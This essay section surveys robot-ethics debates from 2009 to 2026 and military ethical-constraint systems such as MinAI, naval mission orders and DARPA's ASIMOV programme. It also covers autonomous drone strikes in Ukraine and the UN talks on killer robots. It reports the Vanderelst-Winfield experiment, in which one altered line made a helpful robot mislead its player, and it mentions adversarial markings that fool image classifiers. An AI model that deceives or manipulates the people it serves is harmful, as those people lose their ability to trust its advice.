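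Wider use is less of a worry for care robots than for weapons, because every additional hour a care robot spends with a patient might prevent an accident. The risk is that the robot replaces someone who prevented more accidents. If a care home dismisses its night nurse because it has bought a robot with an ethical layer, residents are safer only if the robot prevents more falls than the nurse did. The Bristol experiments did not make this comparison, because only the robot could attempt a rescue.

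## 2009–2020: the case against giving robots moral rules

Some roboticists tried to program moral rules into machines, while others thought the rules should apply to managers, designers and owners. If a care home replaced its night nurse with a robot and a resident fell, for example, most people would blame the manager, not the robot. By 2018, critics were arguing that nobody had given a good reason to build moral machines.

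### Laws for the people who deploy robots

Robin Murphy, the rescue-robot researcher, and David Woods, a systems engineer at Ohio State University, published three replacements for Asimov's laws in 2009. They objected that the First Law makes the robot responsible for safety. In law a robot is a product, and after an accident people look for whoever set it up badly or failed to supervise it. In Ohio State University's *Want Responsible Robotics?* (2009), Woods complained that the cultural view of robots had always been "anti-people, pro-robot". The new laws were roughly as follows:

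1. A human may not deploy a robot unless the robot and the people working with it meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics.
2. A robot must respond to people as suits their roles.
3. A robot must have enough autonomy to protect itself, as long as it can hand over control smoothly and the other two laws are respected.

Robots often lost radio contact, yet few had a routine for stopping or going home when that happened. Murphy and Woods thought designers could not excuse an accident by calling the loss of signal unpredictable, because some such disturbance was bound to occur. They wanted robots to carry recorders like the black boxes in aircraft. They also suggested that developers imagine what a group of experts would write about them after an accident.

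The second law deals with a problem from "The Bicentennial Man", where Andrew has to obey any bully who gives him an order. Under Murphy and Woods's version, a robot could ignore a hacker, or tell someone who exceeded his authority to have a superior confirm the request. The third law is for robots whose operators are far away and see events after a delay. They wrote that making such a robot ask permission for every reflex is like making an astronaut call mission control before ducking.

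Only the first of these laws places a duty on people. The other two describe how a robot should behave. To follow the second law, a robot would have to tell a nurse from a visitor, much as Arkin's governor had to tell a soldier from a civilian. Murphy and Woods acknowledged the irony that their laws call for more capable robots. But the laws did not require a robot to work out what is right, and they gave investigators a person to question. Murphy reported on the CRASAR website that hate mail about the change had already started.

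### The UK principles of robotics

In September 2010, the British research councils for engineering and physical sciences (the EPSRC) and for the arts and humanities held a workshop on robot ethics in the New Forest. According to Winfield (2010), *Can robots be Three Laws safe?*, about 25 people attended, with a core of roboticists and others from fields such as law, philosophy and art history. He wrote that he had always insisted Asimov's laws had "no value whatsoever". Four years later he used them in his own experiments in Bristol, though only as a demonstration.

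The group wrote five principles, which the EPSRC put online in 2011. Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2016), in *Principles of Robotics*, reprint them with a commentary:

1. Robots are tools with many uses. Nobody should design one solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except in the interests of national security.
2. Humans, not robots, are responsible agents. People should design and operate robots to comply, as far as practicable, with the law and with fundamental rights, including privacy.
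3. Robots are products, and their designers should make them safe and secure.
4. Robots are manufactured artefacts. Designers should not use deception to exploit vulnerable users, who should be able to tell that a robot is a machine.
5. It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

Boden and colleagues rejected Asimov's laws mainly because the laws address robots as if they were people. For the fifth principle, they suggested a register like the one for cars, so that anyone injured by a robot would know whom to approach first. They also deleted a phrase that would have let owners build self-defence into a robot, such as a device that gives thieves an electric shock. The principle about deception took much debate to word. One concern was that a lonely owner may grow attached to a toy robot, and the manufacturer could then claim that the toy "needs" something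 expensive.

These principles are compatible with an ethical governor. According to the commentary, people can make sure that robots' actions are designed to obey human laws, and a component that blocks unlawful actions is one way to do so. The group objected to holding the robot responsible, which Arkin had not proposed. But the exception for national security lets states keep designing armed robots, which had caused most of the argument.

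Boddington (2016), in *EPSRC principles of robotics*, argued that if humans are responsible and robots are not, then using a robot in place of a person replaces a responsible agent with a machine that is responsible for nothing. A night nurse is responsible for what she does on her shift. When a robot takes over that shift, the person listed in the register is its owner, who was asleep at the time and may have done nothing wrong. The responsibility gap that arises with robots in war therefore also arises in a care home. The drafters could reply that the law already deals with faulty lifts and boilers. That reply is adequate when the robot malfunctions, but less adequate when it works as designed and fails to notice something that any nurse would have noticed.

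The EPSRC principles were never binding. Szollosy (2017), in *EPSRC Principles of Robotics*, claimed that they had failed to endure because the group that wrote them began without an adequate understanding of what it means to be human. That seems premature, since the British standard on robot ethics, BS 8611, had taken them up only the year before. But in a 2023 update to *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (2016), Joanna Bryson, one of the drafters, instead recommended the five principles of the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries) and the G20. China and 49 other countries had accepted those principles in 2019.

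### One changed line in a helpful robot

Winfield was on both sides of the debate, and with Vanderelst he made one of the best-known arguments against relying on ethical robots. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) starts with a shell game, in which a swindler hides a ball under a cup and a player bets on where it is. An honest assistant that could see through the cups would point to the right cup.

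In the laboratory, one Nao robot played the assistant and another played the human player. Two marked spots on the floor replaced the cups. Only the assistant knew which spot would win. Using a version of the ethical layer, it predicted what would happen if it did nothing, pointed to a spot or walked to one, and chose whichever was best for the player. When the player headed for the losing spot, the assistant pointed to the winning one. Otherwise it did not interfere.

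The researchers then changed the single line of code that puts a value on each outcome. One change made the assistant competitive, so it took the winning spot for itself whatever the player did. Another made it aggressive. It pointed to the losing spot whenever the player was about to win, although it gained nothing by doing so.

The "human" was programmed to follow any advice, so the experiment shows how the assistant would behave but not whether it could fool people. A real player whom the robot had cheated twice would probably stop listening. The more general argument does not depend on this, because a robot needs to know what somebody wants and how she will react in order to help her, and it can use the same knowledge to harm her. Vanderelst and Winfield concluded that developing ethical robots without regulation would increase the risk of misuse. They considered having each robot check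 its rules with a secure server and shut down if the check failed, but they did not expect this to stop a determined designer or hacker.

The competitive robot is weak evidence against ethical robots in particular. It needs the location of the winning spot but hardly needs a model of the player, and anyone could program a robot to walk to a given spot. The aggressive robot does depend on such a model, but so would an ordinary shop robot that predicts which shelf a customer is heading for and how she will respond to a suggestion. The shop robot's owner could use those predictions to steer her towards a worse deal. The finding therefore applies to any robot that can predict and influence people. Research on ethical robots adds to the danger only to the extent that it makes those abilities available sooner or easier to redirect.

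Giving robots moral rules may well make them easier to redirect. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, by Poulsen, Byford and colleagues (2019), Winfield called the few lines of code that hold a robot's ethical rules "a single point of vulnerability". Spreading the rules through the whole program would make them harder to alter but also much harder to inspect. Designers could instead restrict access to the rules, as Arkin did when he required two people's permission to change the stored laws of war. In *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, Cave, Nyrup and colleagues (2018) accepted that ethical reasoning might be especially easy to corrupt, but pointed out that machines without it can be corrupted too, and that adding it might make some machines more resilient.

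A component that can only veto actions is less dangerous to tamper with than the Bristol layer, which can also start them. That ability lets the layer rescue people, but it also let the altered version mislead the player. Disabling a veto-only component returns the robot to how it was before, and altering its rules can make the robot refuse useful actions. Neither change can make the robot start an action that the rest of the software never proposed.

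### Does a robot need ethics, or only safety?

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, examined the reasons machine ethicists had given for their work and found none of them good enough. They used "artificial moral agent" to mean a robot that reasons about moral questions without real-time human input and does more than keep people safe. Poulsen and colleagues answered the critique reason by reason. The eight co-authors wrote separately, and several agreed with parts of it.

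A common argument for building moral machines was that they are inevitable, because robots will keep entering hospitals, homes and armies. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answered that a machine can work in a morally charged place without taking on a moral role. They gave the example of a therapy dog, which nobody expects to reason about ethics. They also cited Corti, software that monitors emergency calls and alerts the operator when a caller's speech and breathing suggest a heart attack, but leaves the operator to decide what to do.

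Fabio Fossa replied that Corti is not autonomous. He argued that if the emergency service automated the operator's whole job, the software would take over the moral part of it too, even if nobody had designed it to. This seems right, but it makes moral machines necessary only if somebody decides to automate the whole job. Fossa thought it naive to expect people to make that decision on purely moral grounds. Winfield agreed with the critics that explicit moral agents were not inevitable.

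Preventing harm is the reason closest to Arkin's work. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins pointed out that engineers already prevent harm by putting guards on lawnmowers and sensors in lift doors, and that people keep chainsaws out of nurseries. If the aim is safety, they argued, makers should sell "safe robots". Calling a machine "moral" encourages users to believe that it cares about them, which may increase sales but deceives the buyer.

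Fossa's best counterexample was a very weak patient of sound mind who decides to stop eating. Her robot carer keeps feeding her without physically hurting her. The robot is safe, yet many people would say that it wrongs her. The example shows that ethics covers more than safety, but not that the robot has to reason about ethics. A designer could program it to stop when a patient refuses food and to call a nurse. The nurse would then do the part that needs moral reasoning, which is judging whether the patient understood her decision.

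Machine ethicists also argued that robots were becoming too complex for engineers to foresee every situation, so robots would have to judge new ones. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins proposed restricting where such robots work. For example, nobody can predict the next move of AlphaGo, Google's program for playing the board game Go, but it can't hurt anyone because all it does is play Go. Erica Neely replied that this restriction would not work for general-purpose robots, because they would meet all sorts of situations.

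Cave and colleagues distinguished factual complexity from ethical complexity. In an automated factory, working out whether a person has walked onto the floor may be very difficult, but the right response, shutting the machines down, is easy to choose. Similarly, a device that estimates a patient's blood sugar from video and offers insulin when it rises above a set level solves a hard factual problem and a trivial ethical one. They thought a machine needs ethical reasoning only where experts cannot write a specific rule for it to follow and the possible situations are too varied to list in advance.

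On this account, Arkin's cemetery rule needs no ethical reasoning, whereas proportionality probably does. The distinction also creates a difficulty for machine ethics, because experts who cannot say what the rule should be will struggle to check whether a machine has found a good one. Bringsjord advised against building life-or-death robots in such cases, and the Andersons did not want machines to act alone where ethicists disagree. Leading machine ethicists would therefore often keep robots out of the cases where moral reasoning would help them most. Cave and colleagues suggested that people might still trust a machine that could explain its reasons. An explanation would help, provided it described how the machine had really decided and was not a persuasive story added afterwards.

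Some authors had also claimed that robots could be better moral reasoners than people because they would be impartial, consistent and never tired. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins replied that "better" requires a standard, and that philosophers disagree about what the moral truths are and whether there are any. Being consistent does not help a machine whose moral judgments are wrong. The lack of an agreed theory is still a problem for the field. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) gives it as a reason not to simply program a settled doctrine into a machine.

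This objection is strong against anyone who promises a morally perfect robot, but much weaker against Arkin, whom the critics mention in the same passage, because he measured his robots against the laws of war. Those laws may be imperfect, but a court can rule that a soldier broke them without first settling whether moral truths exist. The Andersons defended the claim differently, arguing that people evolved to favour themselves and their own group, a bias that a machine need not have. However, a machine that learns from people's moral judgements could learn their bias too.

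The last reason was that building moral machines teaches people about morality, as Gips had hoped. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins objected that people don't reason by ethical theories, so building a machine that runs on one teaches us little about human morality. Winfield cared about this reason more than the others. He regarded his robots as scientific experiments on what a machine needs to behave ethically, and he doubted that it was wise to use them in the real world. His position holds up fairly well against the critique, since laboratory experiments with an e-puck can help answer a scientific question without anyone selling the robot.

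Van Wynsberghe and Robbins wanted a moratorium on the sale of robots said to have ethical reasoning skills, but not on research. Winfield called this premature, because only a handful of laboratory prototypes existed and commercial development had not begun. For the same reason, a moratorium would have disrupted very little at the time. In a fuller reply to the critique, the philosophers Paul Formosa and Malcolm Ryan concluded that there are, on balance, strong reasons to keep developing such machines responsibly. They favoured judging moral machines by context, which fits the evidence better than a general verdict, since the label covers machines as different as a medicine reminder and an armed aircraft.

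### Objections that apply even to a simple veto

A governor that blocks attacks near cemeteries doesn't have to be conscious, have feelings or know any moral truths, so several of the objections apply to it only if someone markets it as a conscience. One of the four risks that Cave and colleagues list is that people might create machines whose own interests count morally, a concern Anderson had raised about Asimov's Andrew. That risk doesn't apply to the governor, because a table of constraints has no interests.

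Other objections apply at least as strongly to a veto. To show how hard it is for a robot to prevent its own misuse, van Wynsberghe and Robbins imagine a couple who have been drinking at home. An argument turns violent, the woman runs to her car to escape, and the car's breathalyser detects alcohol and won't let it start. The example is meant as an argument against moral reasoning in machines, but the breathalyser does no moral reasoning. It is a simple veto that traps the woman because it cannot weigh her danger against the danger of drunk driving. Poulsen replied that a breathalyser should never be a moral agent, because its purpose is to keep everyone safe, but the woman still couldn't escape by car. An emergency override that starts the car and alerts the police would help her more than either view, and it resembles the recorded override in Arkin's design.

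Their other example is an old man who asks his robot for a fourth glass of wine. Neely answered that what the robot should do depends on its purpose. A care robot that the man has agreed to might reasonably refuse, but a robot that only fetches things should bring the wine, just as a grabbing stick would. If he is dying in a hospice and the staff want only to keep him comfortable, the harm to his health hardly matters. A fixed limit of three glasses would be wrong there, and the veto would not reveal the mistake. Somebody has to set the limit for each patient and change it when the patient's condition changes.

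The argument from public trust matters most for the dispute over whether governors reduce harm. The Andersons and others had said that people would trust robots more if the robots followed ethical principles. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins replied that public acceptance doesn't make a technology acceptable, just as people's acceptance of phones that track them doesn't make the tracking right. They also asked whether the public was supposed to trust the algorithm, its designer or the process that produced it, and what information the public would receive in each case.

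Poulsen cites his own study with 102 participants as evidence that people find a care robot acceptable if it adapts to their values, but the critics had not denied this. Winfield doubted that ethical behaviour would increase trust and noted that no field trial had tested the idea. He thought an elderly person would come to trust a robot that could answer "Why did you just do that?" and then behaved as she expected. A robot with a simple veto can answer that question better than most machines because it can name the rule it applied. However, buyers may never ask for an explanation if the robot is described as "ethical".

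Widespread use creates a further problem. According to Cave and colleagues, a small fault that people would tolerate in one driver could become very serious if every car from a large manufacturer had it. They add that some moral conflicts may have no single correct answer, and that machines could override the values of people who would have answered differently. Suppose a manufacturer sells the same care robot everywhere, with a rule against discussing a patient's diagnosis with relatives. The rule protects a patient who wants privacy, but it excludes a family that has always made medical decisions together. A crude veto is worse in this respect than a more sophisticated robot, which might ask the patient what she prefers. Military governors have less of this problem, because the laws of war apply to every army.

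The remaining risk on the list is that people who use moral machines will exercise less moral judgement of their own. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins likewise warned that people who hand over moral decisions could lose the skill of making them. Poulsen compared this to Socrates's complaint that writing would make people forgetful, which Poulsen said had never been shown to be true. The comparison doesn't settle much, since hardly anybody now memorises long poems they can look up. Poulsen's better reply was that people will keep practising moral judgement because they will go on dealing with one another.

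A veto that is rarely used leaves almost all decisions to people, so it is unlikely to erode their moral skills in general. It could still make people less careful about the one decision it checks. An officer who knows that a governor checks every attack may spend less time examining the target himself and miss a mistake by the perception software.

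## 2018–2026: ethical constraints in military systems after Arkin

Critics of moral machines had mostly not objected to a simple veto, and from 2018 military researchers worked on designs closer to one. They gave up on having software judge whether an attack is proportionate and looked for rules that a weapon could apply with little interpretation, or for ways to keep that judgement with people who might be hundreds of miles from the robot.

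### A weapon that can only call off an attack

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, proposed "minimally-just" AI, or MinAI. A person picks the target in the usual way and fires. As the weapon approaches, software in its seeker (the sensor that guides it) checks for a short list of protected things: symbols such as the red cross, sites such as hospitals and schools, and signs of surrender. If it unexpectedly finds one in the area about to be hit, the software overrides the order to strike, follows a failsafe instruction, and logs the decision for later review.

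Galliott and Scholz contrasted MinAI with "maximally-just" systems and called Arkin's governor the most advanced prototype of that kind. The governor has to establish that an attack is permissible, while MinAI only has to detect something that makes it impermissible. They described Arkin's rules as "complex deontic and predicate logic", which exaggerates the contrast. His prototype used plain true-or-false statements, and its cemetery rule would fit on their list. MinAI leaves out the governor's obligations and its table of tolerated damage.

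Galliott and Scholz argued that armies have a moral duty to develop minimally-just AI (MinAI). They thought a maximally-just weapon might do good in some cases, but that nobody was obliged to build one and that its complicated reasoning could introduce fatal errors.

MinAI was meant to prevent accidents such as a missile striking a Red Cross facility or a guided bomb hitting a railway bridge just as a passenger train crosses it. It might well prevent the first. It would probably miss the train, which has no protective symbol and is not on any map of protected sites, unless someone added trains to the list. Buses would then be candidates too, and the list could soon grow as Clarke's laws had.

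Galliott and Scholz also used MinAI to argue against banning AI in weapons, which they took to be the aim of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. But a ban on autonomous weapons would not affect a missile that a person aims and that software can only call off. Such a missile doesn't select its own target, so it falls outside the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon.

The design does fairly well on total harm. An army that adds MinAI to missiles it already owns gains no new way to attack, although its officers might fire a little more freely if they trusted the check. The failsafe itself carries some risk, because a bomb in the air has to come down somewhere, and in a crowded city there may be no empty ground within reach.

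### False red crosses and hidden ones

An enemy could protect an ammunition store from such a weapon by painting a red cross on its roof. This is perfidy, a war crime, but Galliott and Scholz accepted that many fighters ignore the law. They replied that surveillance may pick up new red crosses because the symbol is conspicuous, and that an army can ask the Red Cross whether a suspicious site is real. The weapon also reacts only to symbols that its planners did not expect, so a red cross will not stop the next missile once officers have decided that it is false.

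This last reply works, but the same instruction would also let a missile hit a real hospital. If officers wrongly conclude that a hospital is fake, or don't care whether it is, MinAI will not stop them. It protects hospitals from out-of-date maps and bad luck, but hardly at all from the people who choose the targets. If false red crosses were common, officers would be quicker to dismiss a real one.

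Image-recognition software can also fail in ways that people don't notice. In one experiment, researchers put markings that looked like wear and tear on stop signs, and a neural network classified every one as a 45 mph speed sign. Someone could use the same method to hide a red cross from a seeker, or to paint one that only the seeker would detect. Galliott and Scholz answered with another experiment on the same kind of signs, in which the software had to find each sign in the scene before classifying it, as a weapon would. It got every one right. Galliott and Scholz thought the original team had made the task unrealistic by hand-cropping the images, but conceded that the question needed more research.

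They wanted the code and the training images to be public, so that outsiders could find weaknesses and poorer countries could afford the technology. Publication would also help attackers, at least until armies installed the fixes.

They dealt with jamming too quickly. They argued that if an enemy damages the seeker in self-defence, the target is evidently not a humanitarian one, so the check isn't needed. But an anti-aircraft battery may stand next to a clinic, and a seeker that the battery has blinded can't detect the clinic.

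Surrender is harder to recognize than a symbol such as the red cross, which has a fixed shape, because a soldier who gives up may raise his hands, drop his rifle or just sit down. In WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'*, an NPR report from 2026, the Red Cross legal adviser Georgia Haines doubts that autonomous weapons can understand such signals in context as a person does. Galliott and Scholz acknowledged that the items on their list vary in difficulty and reported no tests of any of them.

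### Limits written into a robot's orders

A group at the US Naval Postgraduate School put ethical constraints in robots' mission orders. In *Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles*, Brutzman, Davis and colleagues criticized earlier approaches to robot ethics as either highly abstract or built into one particular robot. Navies already used orders to control crews they could not talk to. A submarine captain's orders specify a task, an area, a time limit and the actions that need permission. The group's Ethical Control project writes similar orders for robots, in a form that both officers and software can read.

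*Rational Behavior Model (RBM) and Human-Robot Ethical Constraints Using Mission Execution Ontology* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2017) divides a mission into phases, each of which ends in one of three results: success, failure or "constraint". A constraint result can mean that finishing the phase would be unethical, that time has run out, or that the robot can't tell whether it has succeeded. The orders specify what the robot does next in each case. For example, a robot might be ordered to find a boat in a bay. If it succeeds, it reports the boat's position, and if it fails, it goes home. If the boat has entered a forbidden zone, the robot waits outside and asks for instructions.

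With so few possible results, people can test the entire plan before launch. A mission of ten phases, none of them repeated, can unfold in at most

$$3^{10} = 59{,}049$$

ways, and a computer can run through all of them.

Separate software checks the wording of the orders against a mission ontology, a formal vocabulary of goals, prerequisites, limits and each vehicle's abilities. It could detect, for example, that the orders send the robot into a harbour they also forbid it to enter, or that a task needs a sensor the robot lacks. An officer then approves the orders and takes legal responsibility for them. During the mission, the robot applies the limits the officer approved.

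The check for contradictions has the same weakness as Bringsjord's proofs. An order to sink every vessel in a fishing ground could be precise, executable and consistent, and so pass the check, leaving only the officer who reads it to object.

Brutzman, Blais and Wu (2020), in *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, applied the method to four naval scenarios. Raytheon Missiles & Defense, a weapons manufacturer, paid for the work and employed Wu. In one scenario, robots help recover a sailor who has fallen overboard, and in another they track a drifting lifeboat. In a third, they chase pirates trying to capture a merchant ship, warn them, and use lethal force if the fight escalates.

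In the most difficult scenario, which reverses the red cross trick, an enemy makes a hospital ship appear to emit a warship's radio and radar signals. In one version, a swarm of robots immediately attacks the hospital ship, which the report calls a war crime. In the other, the robots' orders require a person to confirm the identification and authorise force first, and the attack does not happen. A missile with MinAI might also have avoided the ship if its seeker had a clear view of the red crosses on the hull.

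As in Arkin's simulations, the governed robots were compared with a very bad alternative, here a swarm that attacks on a signal alone. Most of the improvement also comes from the human confirmation. An officer who has only the same false signals may confirm the mistake, so a person or a machine has to look at the ship more closely.

From the scenarios, the report derived four levels at which officers could qualify a robot, much as sailors qualify for duties on board:

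| Level | What the robot may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic | Save lives in close coordination with the commander | Recovering a sailor |
| 2. Intermediate | Save lives a long way from the commander | Search and rescue |
| 3. Advanced | Use lifesaving or lethal force over long periods, with restraint | Fighting pirates |
| 4. Operational standard | Do the same against an enemy who deceives it | Protecting a fleet |

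Brutzman and his colleagues designed the project for robots that are far away, under water or jammed, yet a robot at level 4 needs a person to confirm its target. If it can't reach anyone, it must either hold its fire or rely on permission that the officer gave in advance. Holding fire is safe for hospital ships, but an enemy could then stop the robots from firing by jamming them. Advance permission keeps the robots useful, but the officer has approved only a description of the target without seeing the target itself.

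This also weakens the promise of a single accountable person. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) argues in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that once a drone loses contact, only what people entered before launch counts for liability, and that a prosecutor is unlikely to charge a commander over deaths he could not foresee. He wrote about drones in general, not the naval project, but an officer who signed careful orders and then lost contact would be in the same position.

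The Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems* says the project aims to make commanders confident when they authorise robots to use lifesaving or lethal force, and adds that Ethical Control "leads to better warfighting". Arkin's critics had warned that a governor would make commanders readier to use armed robots, and that readiness is part of this project's goal. It may be justified if the checks work, but simulated missions against fictional pirates can't establish how much confidence the checks deserve.

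### Measuring ethics instead of building it in

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, runs a programme called Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV). The programme tries to measure how ethically difficult a use of an autonomous weapon is, and how ready a given system is for that use. It does not build weapons or a governor, and it is unrelated to Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark. In December 2024, DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts, with CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, the RTX Technology Research Center, Saab, Systems & Technology Research and the University of New South Wales.

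DARPA's call for proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), suggests a scale for autonomy modeled on "technology readiness levels", which engineers have used since the 1970s to rate how close an invention is to practical use. It compares the scale to the electrical code. An electrician who wires a factory looks up the parts of the code that apply to factories. Similarly, each contractor writes a "reference", a set of measurements that apply to autonomous weapons. Testers use the reference to score an "instance", meaning a particular situation, and an "approach", meaning a particular system's way of handling that situation.

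A lone tank in a desert would presumably count as an easy instance, and the same tank beside a bus stop as a hard one. A system that scored well only on the easy instances would be ready for use only in similar settings. Such scores are potentially more useful than a general verdict on autonomous weapons. Schmitt had relied on commanders to keep inadequate robots away from civilians, and the scores could help them do it.

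The scores start from five principles that the Defense Department adopted for AI: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Contractors must break each principle into things they can measure. DARPA's example for "reliable" is a system that disengages when it shows unintended behaviour. Two of its other examples concern the developers, who should have taken steps to reduce bias and used methods that others can audit. A system could score well on those two because its development was well documented. None of the five examples mentions civilians, although the call requires contractors to respect the laws of war.

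Combining the measurements into a few numbers can also hide a low score. If a system scored 9 on four principles and 1 on the fifth, its average would be 7.4, which looks respectable no matter which principle scored 1. DARPA asked bidders to explain their weights in detail, but someone still has to choose them, as in Gips's sum.

DARPA also set tests for the references. "Coverage" is the share of situations and systems that a reference can score. "Repeatability" concerns how much the score moves when testers change a situation slightly. "Compactness", in the second phase, is the smallest number of dimensions that still gives 90% of the earlier coverage. Repeatability is tricky in ethics because some small changes, such as a soldier raising his hands, should move the score a great deal, while others, such as a tree being two metres further left, should hardly affect it.

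Most of the testing takes place in simulated scenes. DARPA acknowledges that these can't reproduce everything real sensors pick up, and says it wants to measure how weapons reason about ethical situations, not how well they detect and classify objects. This is a sensible limit for a research programme, but a good ASIMOV score would not show how often the weapon mistakes a farmer for a soldier. A commander would need separate evidence of that.

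The contractors approached the problem from quite different backgrounds. Deane-Peter Baker, a professor in a humanities school, leads the New South Wales project, "Adversarial Generative Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems". According to ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness*, his team includes lawyers as well as psychologists, engineers and computer scientists from Arizona State University. The project's title suggests that the team will generate scenarios designed to expose a system's mistakes. Baker said that earlier debate had stayed general, whereas his team would evaluate whether particular systems were ready for battle.

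Lockheed Martin, Saab and RTX (the parent company of the Raytheon business that paid for the naval study) all make weapons, so they are helping to write tests that may one day be used on their own products. DARPA has some protection against this conflict of interest, since a government team tests every reference independently and an outside group advises on ethics and law. Every contractor must also build a simulator where those groups can run their own scenarios.

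The programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible." The plan allowed 24 months for the two phases, so the work would finish around the end of 2026 if it began when DARPA announced the contracts. DARPA's web page *ASIMOV* lists the programme's aims but no scores or findings.

DARPA wants the scores partly to build public acceptance. It argues in its call that technical standards often have to exist before a technology spreads, as with wifi, and that similar standards for autonomy would be critical to its wider acceptance. A reliable benchmark could keep a dangerous system out of service, which neither MinAI nor well-written orders can do. It could also lead a parliament to buy autonomous weapons it would otherwise have refused.

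### The strikes in Ukraine

Galliott and Scholz only proposed their weapon, the naval group worked mainly in simulation, and ASIMOV does not make weapons. No fielded weapon appears to be publicly known to have an ethical governor. This is weak evidence about what armies have, because they reveal little about their targeting software. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) observes that even after an attack, public information does not always show how far people were involved.

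Weapons that choose their own targets seem to have killed people. Castellanos-Jankiewicz dates what was probably the first case to 2024, when a swarm of ten Ukrainian drones hit a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two soldiers. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI had identified the targets: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". His account is not ideal evidence, because he has a commercial interest in making drones sound effective. If his account is right, the software did not need to distinguish soldiers from civilians, because the people who launched the swarm had decided to kill everyone in the area.

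The best-documented case is from Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city near the front. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone, exploded near a petrol station and killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* summarises an investigation by The New York Times. Operators had sent the drone to the petrol station, and software trained to recognise objects such as propane tanks selected the final aim point. On the way, the drone failed to clear a block of flats, hit a wall and exploded beside people sheltering below.

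The evidence that the drone flew itself comes from the Ukrainian side. Air defence officers detected no radio traffic from it or from the others in its group. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* adds that investigators found no antennas for remote control, but did find a small Nvidia computer with unencrypted terrain images and code that listed the kinds of objects to attack. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that it had made the computer, but this does not show how the drone was using it. Ukraine has an obvious interest in how the attack looks. But the readable code is much better evidence than the lack of radio traffic, and other experts could check it if Ukraine shared it.

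Sources describe such weapons differently. Ruberry's (2026) headline was *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, but NPR reported in November, four months after the strike, that people still controlled the weapons in Ukraine remotely. The disagreement may be partly about what counts as the target, since people chose the petrol station but the software chose the particular tank.

A governor might not have saved these three people, and better orders or a better officer would have helped more. The drone crashed before it reached the tanks, so a rule that vetoed the final attack would have come too late. A petrol station carries no protective symbol for MinAI to detect. Arkin's proportionality test might have blocked the mission before launch, but only if the operators had entered an honest estimate of the number of people nearby, and these operators had chosen to target a petrol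 station in a city.

According to Tom's Hardware, the city's defenders have since hung about 240 miles of netting and propped plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the software's image recognition. They are using the same kind of trick as the altered stop signs, but to save lives. This also suggests that rubble or a loose tarpaulin might accidentally hide a red cross from a MinAI seeker just as well.

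Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that his country, too, had recently tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea.

### Restraint by contract and by treaty

A supplier can also try to restrict weapons through its terms of sale. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic and the US Defense Department fell out over the limits of autonomous systems in war. Savage Minds' *Autonomous Weapons and Killer Robots* mentions the dispute while criticising the military's faith in machines. A contractual limit applies before anyone plans an attack, and it doesn't depend on a sensor recognising a hospital. But it binds only the customer who agrees to it, and a large customer can press for different terms or buy from a competitor. It also fails once the customer passes the product on. Nvidia says it does not sell its small computers in Russia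 and did not design them for military use, but they cost a few hundred dollars and it can't track them after the sale.

Discussions of a binding treaty on autonomous weapons took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with 128 member states and protocols that restrict mines and ban blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule. According to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021), Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for preventing treaty negotiations at the 2021 review conference. The United States offered to discuss a voluntary code of conduct, which found little support.

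JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) quotes the chair of the convention's expert group, who wrote in April that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" for autonomous weapons to comply with the law. The experts also agreed on possible elements of an instrument, but not on whether it would be binding.

Going into the November conference, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a treaty, and about 100 countries supported binding rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Before the meeting, NPR reported that the United States wanted to spend five years drafting non-binding guidelines instead.

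The conference ended in a compromise early on 21 November, after five days and a final night of talks. The expert group has two years to develop an instrument and may recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. The conference president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that members settled on "develop" because some delegations had refused to accept "negotiate". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told reporters that a binding treaty was still possible. But the group must also work by consensus, so the states that blocked a treaty in November can block one again in 2028.

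Reports differ on who did most to stop a binding law. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays The Guardian's reporting, blames Russia for delaying tactics from the first day and says the Americans sought a compromise but were reluctant to accept binding rules. It also says France and Germany opposed a binding law, while NPR had listed both as calling for one. The two countries may have wanted binding rules on some weapons and not others, but neither report explains why the accounts differ.

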